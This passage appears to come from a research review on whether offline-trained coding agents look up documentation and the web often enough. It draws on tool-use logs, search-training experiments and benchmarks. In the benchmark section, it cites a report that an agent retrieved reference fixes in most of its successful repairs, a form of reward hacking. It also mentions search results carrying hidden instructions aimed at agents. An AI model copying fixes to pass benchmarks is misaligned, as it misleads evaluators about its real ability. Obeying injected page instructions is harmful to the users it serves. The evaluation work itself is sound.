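The models trained without search had no search tool in the test either. They were prompted to reason step by step and answer, and a model that tried to search anyway got an automatic message to rely on its own reasoning. These gaps therefore measure how much access to Wikipedia helps on these questions. They don't show whether a model trained without search would have used a search tool if offered one.

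Another comparison in the same work does concern willingness. Lin and colleagues trained a version of the smaller model with a working search engine, but deducted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each search. They offered search in the test too:

| | No charge for searching | 0.05 per search |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| Exactly right answers | 38.1% | 33.2% |
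| Searched when asked something nobody can know from memory | 98.5% | 43.3% |

When the model that was penalized for searching did not search, it answered correctly only 36% of the time. Searching would not have fixed every wrong answer, but the drop in overall accuracy suggests that many of the skipped searches would have helped. This is the clearest case here of reinforcement learning causing a model to search too little. The cause was a deliberate penalty rather than a missing internet connection, but time lost on failed lookups would also push an agent to search less.

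AdaSearch gives some reason for optimism. In the first stage of training, the model made ten attempts at each question under a prompt that told it to use only its own knowledge, and five under a prompt that offered search. It then did about as well in each mode as a model trained for that mode alone. A model can therefore do two thirds of its practice without search and still search well, provided that the prompt makes clear whether it can search. A coding model that trains offline on repositories and online on research questions might likewise keep both abilities. But Lin and colleagues needed a separate training stage to teach the model when to search, so the result is more about how well a model can search than whether it will choose to.

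### What coding experiments add

Song and colleagues blocked a coding agent from using `git log` and `git show`, which withheld the project's history but not the network. They blocked the commands both while collecting fine-tuning examples and during reinforcement learning. If the agent tried either one, the environment returned a message that the command was not allowed and that the agent should use another.

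Giving these commands back in a test would be a small withheld-tool experiment, but the agent's score would be hard to interpret. A slight drop could come from lack of practice with project history, turns wasted on history that doesn't help, or chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark on which the agent solved 61.4%, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way. To show that lack of practice caused the drop, researchers would need to train a second agent with the commands allowed and count how often each agent used them.

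Project history is also an imperfect substitute for documentation, because an agent that reads it could succeed by copying the reference fix. Training an agent with an explicit prohibition differs from training it with connections that fail, because an agent that has often read that a command is forbidden may keep avoiding it, expecting the rule to apply everywhere.

A habit learned in training may not carry over to a different harness. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes poor transfer between harnesses, though the extent varied with the direction. Training on rollouts from OpenHands, a harness specialised for software repair, helped little in another harness called SWE-agent, while transfer in the opposite direction was moderately successful. The Qwen team also found that training on more tool-call formats, with the amount of data held constant, gave better results on SWE-bench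 Verified.

If a reluctance to search does not carry over from the training harness to a new one, good search habits learned in other harnesses may not carry over either. But the transfer results measure completed repairs after training on recorded examples, with no reinforcement learning and no count of lookups, so they show only that changing the harness can change behaviour a great deal.

In the same report, the Qwen team tested whether models could write tool calls in the exact formats that five different harnesses require. GLM-4.7, a model from another developer, was right 100% of the time in one harness and 0% in another. In the second harness, a log that records only valid calls would show no tool use even if the model had tried to call tools.

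### How far zooming and trivia can stand in for documentation

The zoom experiment has the right structure, because the researchers withheld a tool from one copy of a model and later offered it to both, but zooming into an image is quite different from searching documentation. The enlarged region was already in the picture, so the model could often manage without the tool. In the payments example, the unit of the amount isn't recorded anywhere on the machine. A lookup could therefore help much more than a zoom, and an agent that practised with a network would get a stronger training signal about when to search. Searching also takes more skill than zooming, which requires little more than four coordinates.

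Question-answering experiments test the skill of looking things up more directly, but they are less like a coding agent's decision about when to do it. When searching carried no penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model searched on every question, including the roughly 28% it could answer from memory. Always searching works well for a quiz, but a coding agent makes hundreds of small choices in one task and has to pick out the few that need a lookup.

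The models in these experiments are also much smaller than leading coding models, and most had little or no training with the tool beforehand. A coding model that is also trained on web research is closer to Qwen3-VL, for which withholding the tool made little difference. The zoom result makes a loss from offline training quite believable for a model with weak search habits, but suggests a smaller effect for a leading model with extensive search training. The evidence for the smaller effect comes from one model and one tool, and nobody knows how much search practice would be enough to protect a coding agent.

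### The missing experiment

A direct test could train three copies of one coding model on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and number of rollouts. The original model, without further training, would serve as a baseline.

| Version | Network during training | Search tool in the prompt during training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No further training | No further training |
| Sealed | None | None |
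| Refused | None | Described, but every request fails at once |
| Filtered | Documentation open, reference fixes blocked | Described and working |

Comparing the sealed copy with both the baseline and the filtered copy would show whether the agent lost the habit of searching or never learned it. The refused copy would show how failed requests affect the agent, and another copy could be trained with requests that hang instead of failing at once. The filtered copy should search a frozen collection of web pages, because live pages change during training and may contain the reference fix.

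The choice of training tasks matters as much as network access. If every task can be solved from local files, the filtered copy gains little from searching, and all the copies may end up alike. Researchers could run the experiment once with only such tasks and once with a mixture that includes library upgrades whose documentation is essential. They should also repeat it with a starting model that has already had search training, because the two Qwen models responded so differently. A small model can learn enough for a first test, which would keep the cost down. Song and colleagues also applied their method to a 4-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 27.6% to 33.4%.

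After training, every version would get the same working search tool in a harness that none of them had seen. The test tasks should include library changes made after the models' training data ends, and some of these should change behaviour without causing an error, as the payment unit change did. Hidden tests would have to check for those silent changes. Other tasks should need no lookup, so that an agent gets no credit for searching indiscriminately.

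To find out which lookups are worthwhile, researchers could run each version on each task several times with no network to estimate $p_0$, and several more times with the relevant page pasted into the prompt to estimate $p_1$. The second estimate is an upper limit, because a real search may not find the page. The split into mass, policy and quality then applies to the tasks where $p_1 - p_0$ is large enough to make looking worthwhile.

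Two further runs would help to explain a low lookup rate. In one, the prompt would tell the agent to check the documentation, which would test its skill at lookups separately from its willingness to do them. In the other, the agent would work through several tasks in a row with a reliable connection. If its lookup rate recovers after a few useful searches, it had probably learned to recognise machines without internet access rather than lost the habit of looking things up. The logs should include malformed and blocked requests as well as successful ones.

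To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the lookup rate from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 350 tasks per version, or somewhat fewer if they compare the versions task by task. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because a single pair could easily mislead. Hu and colleagues' three copies ended with tool use anywhere from 5% to 75% after small differences in preparation.

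The results would count against the hypothesis if the sealed copy looked things up as often as the baseline and the filtered copy on tasks where a lookup helps, and if the data were precise enough to rule out a shortfall of, say, ten percentage points. If the sealed copy matched the baseline but fell short of the filtered copy, offline training would have failed to teach the habit of looking things up, but would not have weakened it. If the sealed copy looked things up less often than both but solved just as many of the tasks that depend on documentation, the change in habit would be real but would do no practical harm on those tasks.

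## How often working agents consult documentation and the web

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have collected millions of tool calls from coding agents doing real work. In the two largest collections that count web calls separately, web calls make up 1% or less of the total. This low share doesn't by itself show that agents search too little, because most steps in a coding session need no lookup.

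### Needed calls and actual calls

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measure separately whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one. Each model first attempted every question ten times without the tool. If it failed at least once, they counted the tool as needed for that model and that question. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave these results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, when it had a search tool:

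| | Model searched | Model didn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Search needed | 98 | 130 |
| Search not needed | 122 | 467 |

The model skipped 57% of the searches it needed, and more than half of the searches it made were unnecessary. Its overall search rate still looks almost perfect, because it searched on 220 questions and needed to search on 228.

The tests covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models either skipped a tool call they needed or made one they didn't need on 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions, and on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems with a calculator. Whether a model called a tool too often or too rarely depended on the tool as well as the model. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems but needed it on only 14%. On TruthfulQA, it skipped needed searches more often than it made unneeded ones. A coding agent that runs far too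 many shell commands could similarly search the web too little.

The models often skipped a tool even when their internal activations gave some sign that they needed it. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to predict whether the tool was needed, which worked well for most models on arithmetic and less well on TruthfulQA. In most cases where tool use didn't match need, the mismatch arose between this internal signal and the model's action. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

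None of these are coding tasks, and "needed" is a looser standard than the one for underuse. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will fail at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, and the test then counts the question as needing the tool. The test estimates $p_0$, the chance of success without a lookup, but not $p_1$ or $c$, so it doesn't show whether the tool would have fixed the error or whether the call was worth making.

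The four-way count is still the right way to organize the evidence, but the available records of coding sessions fill in only part of it. They show how many calls agents made but not how many they needed.

### Web calls in recorded sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their agents' work publicly. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own day-to-day use of Claude Code and Codex. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 52 users and 8,058 sessions. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform, nearly all of them running Copilot. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) provides a much smaller set, from a workshop where curators of biological data used Claude Code.

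| Source | Agents | Tool calls | Calls labelled as web or lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Eight main agents; 69% of sessions from Claude Code | 1,996,558 | 0.3% web search and fetch |
| SyFI TraceLab | Claude Code and Codex | 743,819 | 1.0% "web/remote/lookup" |
| Richards and colleagues | Almost all Copilot | 28,487,431 | No separate count; browser use is part of a remaining 2.6% |
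| *Agents for Everyone* | Claude Code | 5,816 | 4% web fetch, 13% lookups of biological terms |

In SWE-chat, the 0.3% amounts to 6,979 calls, or about four for every ten sessions. This is a minimum, because agents can also reach the web in other ways. Network commands in the shell account for another 1.6% of calls, but these include `ssh` and `scp`, which log in to other machines and copy files, as well as `curl`, which can download a page. Tools that users add through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, account for 1.4% and may include documentation search. Even if every call in both groups were a lookup, the total would be only 3.3%. A further 10.5% of calls run git or GitHub's command-line program, and some may read issue threads.

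The SWE-chat and TraceLab pages don't split web calls by agent, but TraceLab's figures can be used to calculate an upper limit for each. SyFI TraceLab reports that Claude Code's three most used tools account for about 260,000 calls, or 85.0% of its total, which puts the total at around 306,000. The same calculation gives about 440,000 for Codex. The web category contains roughly 7,400 calls, which would be 2.4% of Claude Code's calls if it had made all of them, or 1.7% of Codex's if Codex had. By this measure, neither agent uses its labelled web tools often.

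Lookups through the shell are harder to find. In *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues split shell commands into the programs they run. A Claude Code command runs 5.62 programs on average and a Codex command 1.53, so a download can be one part of a longer chain. Python scripts, which can also fetch pages, make up 3.7% of the programs Claude Code runs and 10.0% of those Codex runs. According to SyFI TraceLab, the public data keep the names of common programs but not their arguments, so a researcher can count uses of `curl` but can't tell whether the agent was downloading a migration guide or testing the developer's own server.

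AgentLogs keeps tool-call arguments, so somebody could use it to count documentation requests. The published summary puts 3.8% of calls in a category for GitHub operations, but this can't serve as a lookup rate because the category includes posting comments as well as reading issues. Copilot's firewall has probably also blocked some attempts to read documentation.

The workshop shows how much an agent's use of outside sources depends on the task. Claude Code supplied most of the SWE-chat sessions, yet web fetches made up more than ten times as large a share of its calls in the workshop as in SWE-chat. The curators also had a dedicated tool for looking up biological terms, which was among the most used. The agent ran some other lookups from the shell, using `curl` to query databases such as PubMed. The workshop was small, and its exercises may have explicitly asked for lookups. But Claude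 Code clearly consults outside sources often when the work requires it and the tools are available.

Visits counted at the documentation site instead of in the agent's log can also mislead, because the number of requests per prompt varies by product. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that for a single prompt, Claude Code sent a documentation site one request, Cursor two, Junie three and Cline four. Raw traffic would therefore make Cline appear to read documentation four times as often as Claude Code, even if their users gave them the same pages to read.

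Whether 0.3% is too low depends on how often agents need the web. An average SWE-chat session contains about 110 tool calls and 0.4 web calls. If one session in five involved something like the changed payments library, and one page were enough to resolve the problem, agents would need 0.2 web calls per session, half as many as they make. If every session needed three pages, agents would be making at most 13% of the calls they need. Both assumptions are invented, and the logs can't rule out either one.

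### What agents read inside a repository

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how agents use documentation. Its 557 sessions come from SWE-chat, so they don't represent a separate group of users from that dataset's. Of the 94,813 events extracted from these sessions, such as tool calls and reasoning steps, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documentation, and 56.7% of sessions contained at least one such event.

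Agents wrote documentation nearly as often as they read it. They consulted a document 1,615 times and created or edited one 1,401 times. The documents were mostly ones that exist because of agents:

| Type of document | Share of all interactions | Share of consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for agents, such as AGENTS.md | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% |
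| Configuration | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| README files | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Changelogs | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Most of this reading is not the kind of lookup this report is about, since an agent that rereads its own plan learns nothing about a library that changed after its training. API references and changelogs are closer to that kind, and agents consulted them 48 times in all, or about once every 12 sessions.

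The low figure for API references could mean that agents ignore documentation, or that they find what they need in source code or online. There may have been little to read in the repositories, because an API reference stored there usually describes the project's own interface. The payments library's reference and migration guide would normally be on the library's website, and Gao and Chen can't observe visits to websites. They do count a dependency's README when it is inside the project folder.

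Their data on failures come closer to a test of underuse, since an error is often a sign that the agent's knowledge is wrong. They identified 2,034 failures, meaning failed tests, failed builds and tool errors, and recorded what the agent did first in response:

| First response | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Read code | 31.0% |
| Retry the same action | 19.9% |
| No recovery action in the period examined | 15.6% |
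| Edit directly | 15.3% |
| Search code | 12.3% |
| Read documentation | 5.4% |
| Ask the user | 0.4% |

Agents retried the failed action almost four times as often as they opened a document. In the payments example, retrying would not help, because calling `charge()` again would produce the same error. But many tool errors, such as a mistyped file path, have nothing to do with documentation, and for some errors a retry is sensible. The categories also don't include web search, so an agent that went straight to the library's website would be counted in another category, perhaps as having taken no recovery action.

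Reading documentation first had the highest success rate, resolving 7 of 11 failures, compared with 45 of 160 for editing directly. The other 98 cases had no test or build result to show whether the failure was resolved. With only 11 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval for reading documentation first runs from 35% to 85%, and Gao and Chen decline to rank the strategies.

However, agents often open documents without being told to. By the same count, 70.2% of documentation interactions were self-initiated, 20.4% followed a user's instruction and 7.5% followed a failure. For consultations alone, the self-initiated share was 62.5%. This is evidence against the idea that these agents have lost all inclination to read documents. It is weaker evidence about web lookups, because so many of the documents were instructions and notes written for agents. The search for a cause also covers only the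 four preceding events. If a user asks the agent at the start of a session to follow the project's guide, and the agent opens it ten steps later, that will probably count as self-initiated.

Reading a document also didn't reliably lead to action. Within three events of consulting one, agents ran a test 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% elsewhere in the same sessions, and the gap remained after adjusting for the stage of the work. It is unclear whether agents edited code more often after reading, because the raw rates were almost equal, at 23.2% and 22.1%, but the adjusted odds were a third higher after reading. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked its code against a document, although agents could have done so in reasoning that the logs don't show.

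Simple rules based on file names couldn't classify over half of the documentation events, so a language model labelled 500 of the ambiguous file paths. No person has checked those labels, and the figure for working notes depends on them. Comments inside source files don't count as documentation.

Claude Code interacted with documentation in 62.6% of its sessions, OpenCode in 45.5% and Codex in 37.2%. These figures partly reflect how each product writes its logs, so Gao and Chen warn against treating the differences as differences in behaviour. One group of agents seemed never to interact with documentation until they extracted file names from its shell commands. They expect some undercounting to remain for agents that work mainly through the shell.

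### How human developers compare

There is no good human figure to compare with these rates. Gao and Chen review research from before language models, which found that developers relied more on code and colleagues than on documentation, were wary of outdated documents, and searched the web for information from outside the project. This research and the studies of developers' sources and migration guides described earlier show that people look things up, and where, but not how many lookups an ordinary upgrade or bug fix takes.

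It isn't clear that people read project documentation more than agents do. Agents read some in more than half of the sessions that Gao and Chen examined, mostly on their own initiative, and Gao and Chen point out that documentation researchers have long tried to encourage human developers to do this. People and agents may differ more in what they read. Research on people has concentrated on API references, while the agents mostly opened instructions and plans.

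The share of tool calls that go to the web is also hard to compare with anything researchers would measure in people. An agent may make a separate call for each short passage of code it reads, which makes web calls look rare. Time is hard to compare too, because the TraceLab data records how long a tool took to return a result, while a person's time on a documentation page is mostly spent reading. By that measure, web and remote calls took 33.5 of about 3,089 hours of tool time, or 1.1%. A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same tasks and record which pages each opened and which mistakes those pages prevented.

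Even then, a lower rate for agents could be reasonable, except on interfaces that changed after the model's training.

In interactive sessions, the user may do some of the looking up. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, often with corrections, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In one of their examples, the user had to point out an available API field that the agent had overlooked. If a user reads the documentation and types the answer into the session, the agent's log contains no lookup. The log then understates how much the user and agent together consulted documentation, but the agent might have spared the user this work by looking things up more readily.

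### Why these records can't identify the cause

Even if a better analysis showed that Codex makes needed lookups half as often as Claude Code, offline training would be only one possible explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about their training environments to establish which of their models practised coding without internet access, for how long, or how much search training they also had. Outside researchers therefore can't sort the recorded sessions by whether the model was trained offline or online. The logs also don't include sessions from the same model before its coding training.

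The harness could produce the same difference, because the products differ in their search tools, network limits and prompts. Zhu and colleagues, who study the computing load that agents create, similarly acknowledge that they can identify patterns from outside logs but can only infer the mechanisms behind those patterns.

Users and tasks also differ. TraceLab's users mostly do computing research, and their agents may need the web at different points from an agent that maintains an online shop. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from a single repository, the logging tool's own. Baumann and colleagues note that a session never reaches the SWE-chat dataset if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. The dataset therefore omits some of the most relevant failures, and may well be missing sessions in which an agent wasted an afternoon because it never read a migration guide.

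AgentLogs avoids some of these problems. It includes failed sessions and the full text of commands, and nearly all of its sessions use one agent product with a choice of models. Claude models account for 56.4% of sessions and GPT models for 17.5%, while the model is unknown for 25.3%. Richards and colleagues have not compared lookups across models, but others could do so by matching sessions by type of task. Such a comparison would remove much of the difference due to the harness. The models would still differ in size, in what they remember and in the rest of their training, so a gap between them would not by itself be evidence of an effect of offline training. A developer that knows which of its own models trained without a network could test for that effect more directly.

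## Whether more searching improves the code

BeyondSWE, by Chen and colleagues, offers the most direct evidence on whether more searching improves the code, because it compares agents' results on the same tasks with more and less searching. Session logs show how often agents search, but not whether they would have written better code if they had searched more.

### The tasks

The benchmark's 500 tasks come from 246 repositories and belong to four families:

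| Family | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-repository issues | 200 | Extend Siphon, a weather-data library, to fetch readings from all stations at once, which depends on a change to the weather server's own code |
| Domain-specific fixes | 72 | Repair a molecular dynamics package, which can require knowledge of chemical bonding |
| Dependency migration | 178 | Move a whole project from NumPy 1 to NumPy 2 |
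| Building from a specification | 50 | Write a complete library in an empty folder from a description of its public functions |

The cross-repository issues come from pull requests with links to outside pages, which suggests that the original developers had looked something up. Three experts had to agree that each domain-specific fix required specialist knowledge and could not be worked out from the error messages alone. The specifications replace the library's name with a placeholder, so an agent can't search for the original by name.

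A repair or migration counts as solved if all its tests pass. A library built from a specification is scored by the share of tests it passes. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four task families' scores, so one domain-specific fix counts for almost three times as much as one cross-repository issue.

### Telling an agent to search

Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex with and without instructions to integrate web search into its work. With the instructions, it made about 2.8 times as many web searches, and its overall score rose from 48.48 to 56.65.

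| Family | Gain in percentage points | Additional tasks solved, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific fixes | 19.4 | 14 of 72 |
| Cross-repository issues | 8.9 | 18 of 200 |
| Dependency migration | 4.2 | 7 or 8 of 178 |
| Building from a specification | 0.1 | Not comparable |

Both runs used the same model and harness, and the agent made some web searches even without the instruction, so it already had a working search tool. The simplest explanation for the 40 or so extra solutions is that GPT-5.4 could already find and apply the information but searched too rarely.

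Chance alone probably doesn't explain the overall gain. The average gain was 8.2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The margins are wider for individual task families, about 16 points for domain-specific fixes and 10 for migrations. The true margins are probably narrower because both runs used the same tasks, but the migration gain could still be zero.

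The prompt may also have helped in ways unrelated to searching more. In their prompts for SearchSWE, their own search-enabled harness, Chen and colleagues tell the agent to reproduce the problem with a script before editing, run the related tests afterwards, and reread the task at the end. For domain-specific fixes, they also warn it not to upgrade fragile scientific packages and remind it to check whether a changed numerical result is scientifically correct. Their published rollouts for GPT-5.4 in Codex are labelled SearchSWE, so the prompt for those runs was presumably similar. If the ordinary Codex prompt lacked these instructions, some of the gain came from more careful testing. Running the same prompt with the search tool turned off would show how much.

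The SearchSWE prompts also tell agents how to search, for example to prefer official documentation to tutorials and to include the installed version in the query. Some of the skill that agents seem to have had already but not used may therefore come from these instructions.

Solution leakage is a more serious worry. Three of the four families consist of problems whose fixes are public, so an agent that searches more has more chances to find them. The paper describes its blocklist for the target repository only as part of SearchSWE. It mentions no such filter for Codex's built-in search, which a filter on the agent's shell would not affect. Leakage happens on other benchmarks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor found Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro.

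Leakage could explain why the only family with no real gain is the one in which the library's name is hidden. But honest searching would produce the same result, because a specification already contains what the agent needs. Copying alone does less to explain the differences among the other families. The reference fix for a NumPy migration is as public as the fix for a molecular dynamics package, yet the domain-specific fixes gained more than four times as much. The published rollouts come with a file on web cheating, and other researchers can use the rollouts to recalculate the gain after excluding every task in which the agent reached the reference fix.

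### Why migrations gained so little

GPT-5.4 gained only 4.2 points on dependency migrations, which is surprising because they are the task most like the payments example. The paper's appendix gives scores for seven other models with and without search tools. Only three of them improved on migrations with the tools, and the average change was a loss of 0.7 points.

This is probably largely because the upgraded library is already on the machine, so the agent can read its source code and see which calls now fail. Chen and colleagues also chose the migrations from 23 widely used packages, including Pydantic and Django, and many models will have seen the major changes to these packages in training. So $p_0$ in the earlier formula is already fairly high, and a migration guide can't raise $p_1$ much above it.

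Migrations also require a lot of work beyond what an agent can look up in documentation. The average reference fix changes 282 lines in 8.4 files. Suppose a project calls the old interface in 20 places and the agent has a 3% chance of overlooking each one. It will then miss at least one in 46% of attempts, however well it knows the new interface, and the task counts as unsolved if even one test fails.

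The payments example is different because nothing on the machine records the unit and the change isn't in the model's training data. It is more like the domain-specific fixes, where the missing information may be a scientific definition that isn't in the code. The small gain on migrations suggests that agents often manage well-known upgrades without documentation, but it doesn't show that they could manage obscure or silent ones.

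### Giving other models search tools

In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues tested eight models in OpenHands and in SearchSWE, which adds search and browser tools. The SearchSWE prompts also included instructions for using what the agent found. The machine, the other tools and the 200-turn limit were the same in both.

Seven of the eight models had a higher average with search. The results for individual families were less consistent. The score was higher with search in 20 of the 32 pairs and lower in 10 (31.2%). Of the seven models in the appendix, four had a higher average with search, and the score was lower in 12 of their 28 pairs.

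Many of these changes are too small to interpret. One domain-specific fix is worth 1.4 points, and several losses are smaller than that. Averages over the seven appendix models are steadier. With search, the average score rose by 3.0 points on domain-specific fixes and 1.0 on cross-repository issues, but fell by 0.4 on building libraries from a specification. Chen and colleagues suggest that fragments of information from the web make a library's design less coherent, though a loss that small could easily be noise.

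Models that searched more did not reliably gain more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made about one search per task and gained 2.0 points on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 4.2 to 5.4 searches per task, depending on the family, and lost 0.2 points. The extra searches may not have caused the loss, because a model may search more when it is stuck. But it means developers can't fix the problem by rewarding every search.

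Raising an agent's reasoning effort, which makes it think for longer, isn't a reliable fix either. *Agent Ecosystem Testing* quotes a warning in OpenAI's Codex documentation that higher effort can lead to unnecessary searching or worse output. In its own retrieval test, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex made more tool calls and took longer at the "extra high" setting than at lower ones, and their output was no better and sometimes worse. The test had no clear stopping point, which probably encouraged wasted calls.

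Searching doesn't necessarily make a task much longer. With search tools available, GLM-4.7's average number of turns fell from 105.4 to 102.0, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 82.2 to 86.8. Chen and colleagues think that a useful page can replace some of the trial and error on the local machine. If so, the time $c$ that a lookup adds to a task is often less than the time it takes to read the page.

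In the first version of the paper, models specialised for coding had the most trouble with search. Seed-Coder did worse with search in three of the four families. Chen and colleagues suggested that training for code may favour reasoning within a repository over using outside knowledge, which is close to the hypothesis about offline training.

The revised figures weaken that suggestion. Seed-Coder-1.8 improves in two families and gets worse in two. Qwen3-Coder-Plus, another coding specialist, has the largest average gain of the seven appendix models, at 2.6 points, although it starts from a score of only 10.5. Coding specialists also differ from general models in many ways besides network access during training.

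### Three ways a search goes wrong

Chen and colleagues examined failed tasks in which the agent had searched, and they describe three kinds of mistake with a case for each.

In the Siphon task, the agent found evidence that was too general. It realised that it needed the weather server's source code and searched for the right file, but the search engine returned a help page for users. According to that page, a program could query the service with "just a timestamp". The page did not explain whether to leave out the station, set it to an empty value or ask for all stations. The agent left the station out in some cases, which worked for simple requests but failed the tests for unusual ones. The agent could have tried to download the server's code, because the blocklist covered only Siphon's own repository and the system prompt suggested cloning useful repositories.

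Another agent followed advice for the wrong version of Django. Its task was to fix how behave-django, a testing tool, loads test data on a machine with an old version of Django. Without checking the version, the agent assumed it was Django 5.2, searched for changes in that release, and rewrote a setup method in the newer style. The older Django runs that method on each individual test, so the rewrite broke the test suite. One command would have shown the installed version, and the SearchSWE prompt tells agents to check it.

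The remaining mistake involves misleading keyword matches. An agent had to add support for repo-review, a little-known tool that groups its checks into "families". It searched for the tool's name with words such as "checks" and "families". The first result was the right documentation, but the others included a page about building-design software, a guide to legal software and a state government's workforce programme. The agent then fell back on a common way of registering Python plugins, which registered the plugin twice and failed a test that expected only one.

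Chen and colleagues blame the irrelevant results for this failure, but the case doesn't establish that. The right page was the agent's top result, and the agent might have made the same mistake without searching. Repeating the attempt several times with only the relevant result would show whether the irrelevant ones did any harm. The three cases were also selected, so they can't show how common each mistake is.

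All three agents were willing to search, but they misjudged what they found, such as whether a page was detailed enough and whether it applied to the machine they were using. An agent that had never practised with real web pages might well make these mistakes, but so might one that had practised a great deal and still had poor judgement.

The harness may also contribute to low scores. SearchSWE's browser tool gives the agent a summary of each page rather than the page itself. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the summary for the goal that the agent specifies. The summary can easily omit a detail that a repair depends on, so a low score doesn't always reflect a lack of skill in the agent.

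### When the page is wrong

A lookup can also replace a correct answer with a false one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond to false information from a tool. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. The models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and 12.6% of the time when it came from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name.

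Relying on a search result is reasonable if the model doesn't know the answer, so Yang and colleagues looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. On these questions, the models switched to the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rate was between 33.3% and 40.0%.

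The effect on the value of a lookup depends on how much the agent already knows. Let $e$ be the probability that the page is wrong, $s$ the agent's success rate when the page is right, and $o$ the rate at which a wrong page displaces a correct answer. If a wrong page never helps, then

$$p_1 = (1-e)\,s + e\,p_0(1-o),$$

and a lookup raises the chance of success only when

$$e < \frac{s - p_0}{s - p_0(1-o)}.$$

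In the payments example, $p_0$ is 50% and $s$ is 95%. With $o$ at 56.4%, a lookup makes correct code more likely as long as fewer than 61% of pages are wrong. For a familiar function that the agent gets right 98% of the time from memory and 99% of the time with a correct page, a lookup helps only if fewer than 1.8% of pages are wrong. An agent that looks everything up could therefore write worse code than one that looks up only what it doesn't know, even if nearly every page it reads is accurate.

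These values of $o$ come from trivia questions. Coding agents may do better because running the code exposes some false information, though it would not expose a wrong payment unit.

Yang and colleagues also altered the output of the models' arithmetic program, and the models replaced a correct answer with the wrong number in 33.5% of cases. Some models questioned a false result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but still passed on the false one. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between what models know and what they do when deciding whether to call a tool. Telling the models to verify tool results reduced the problem for all three kinds of tool that Yang and colleagues tested, with little loss of accuracy when the tool was right. The further training they tried helped less.

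### When the page is hostile

Some of the pages that searches return are malicious. The WebSec Benchmark, which AIR Research Lab published in November 2026, measures how often search services return such pages for ordinary programming queries. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab sent 4,719 queries to eight services and checked more than 282,000 results. Every service returned known malicious content, in 0.8% to 2.2% of searches depending on the service.

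Some of the pages contained hidden instructions for agents, and others imitated the documentation of a real package under a slightly misspelled name. Attackers had also bought abandoned domains that still ranked well in search results. One page, built to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects, led to a repository that had distributed malware.

Across all eight services, 534 searches returned content already known to be malicious, about 1.4% of the total. An agent that makes one search per task, as Gemini 3 Pro did on BeyondSWE, would see such a result in about 1.4% of tasks. With five searches per task, the figure would be about 7%, assuming each search carries the same independent risk. But the benchmark counts what the services returned, and an agent might never open the page or run the command on it.

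AIR Research Lab belongs to AIR Security, which has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The company has not released the queries or the scanner that classified the pages, so nobody outside it can check the rates.

The queries may not be typical either. The lab selected the 850 sessions with the most searching from 8,684 recorded sessions and wrote plausible queries based on them, which agents did not necessarily send themselves. Still, known malicious pages turn up in ordinary programming searches, and each extra search adds a small risk that should be counted in $c$.

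### Willingness or skill

The main problem for GPT-5.4 in Codex seems to be that it doesn't search when it could, since a prompt alone raised its score by 8 points. The gain from more searching may be smaller than that, because the prompt also gave other instructions and leakage may have raised the score. It could also be larger, because the agent may still have skipped useful searches.

Many of the models in SearchSWE seem to be limited more by how well they use search than by how much they search. They had a search tool and instructions on when and how to use it, yet a third of their results got worse. Some of those declines are noise, and the browser tool's summaries may explain some of the others, but in the three failed tasks, agents mishandled information that was relevant or easy to check.

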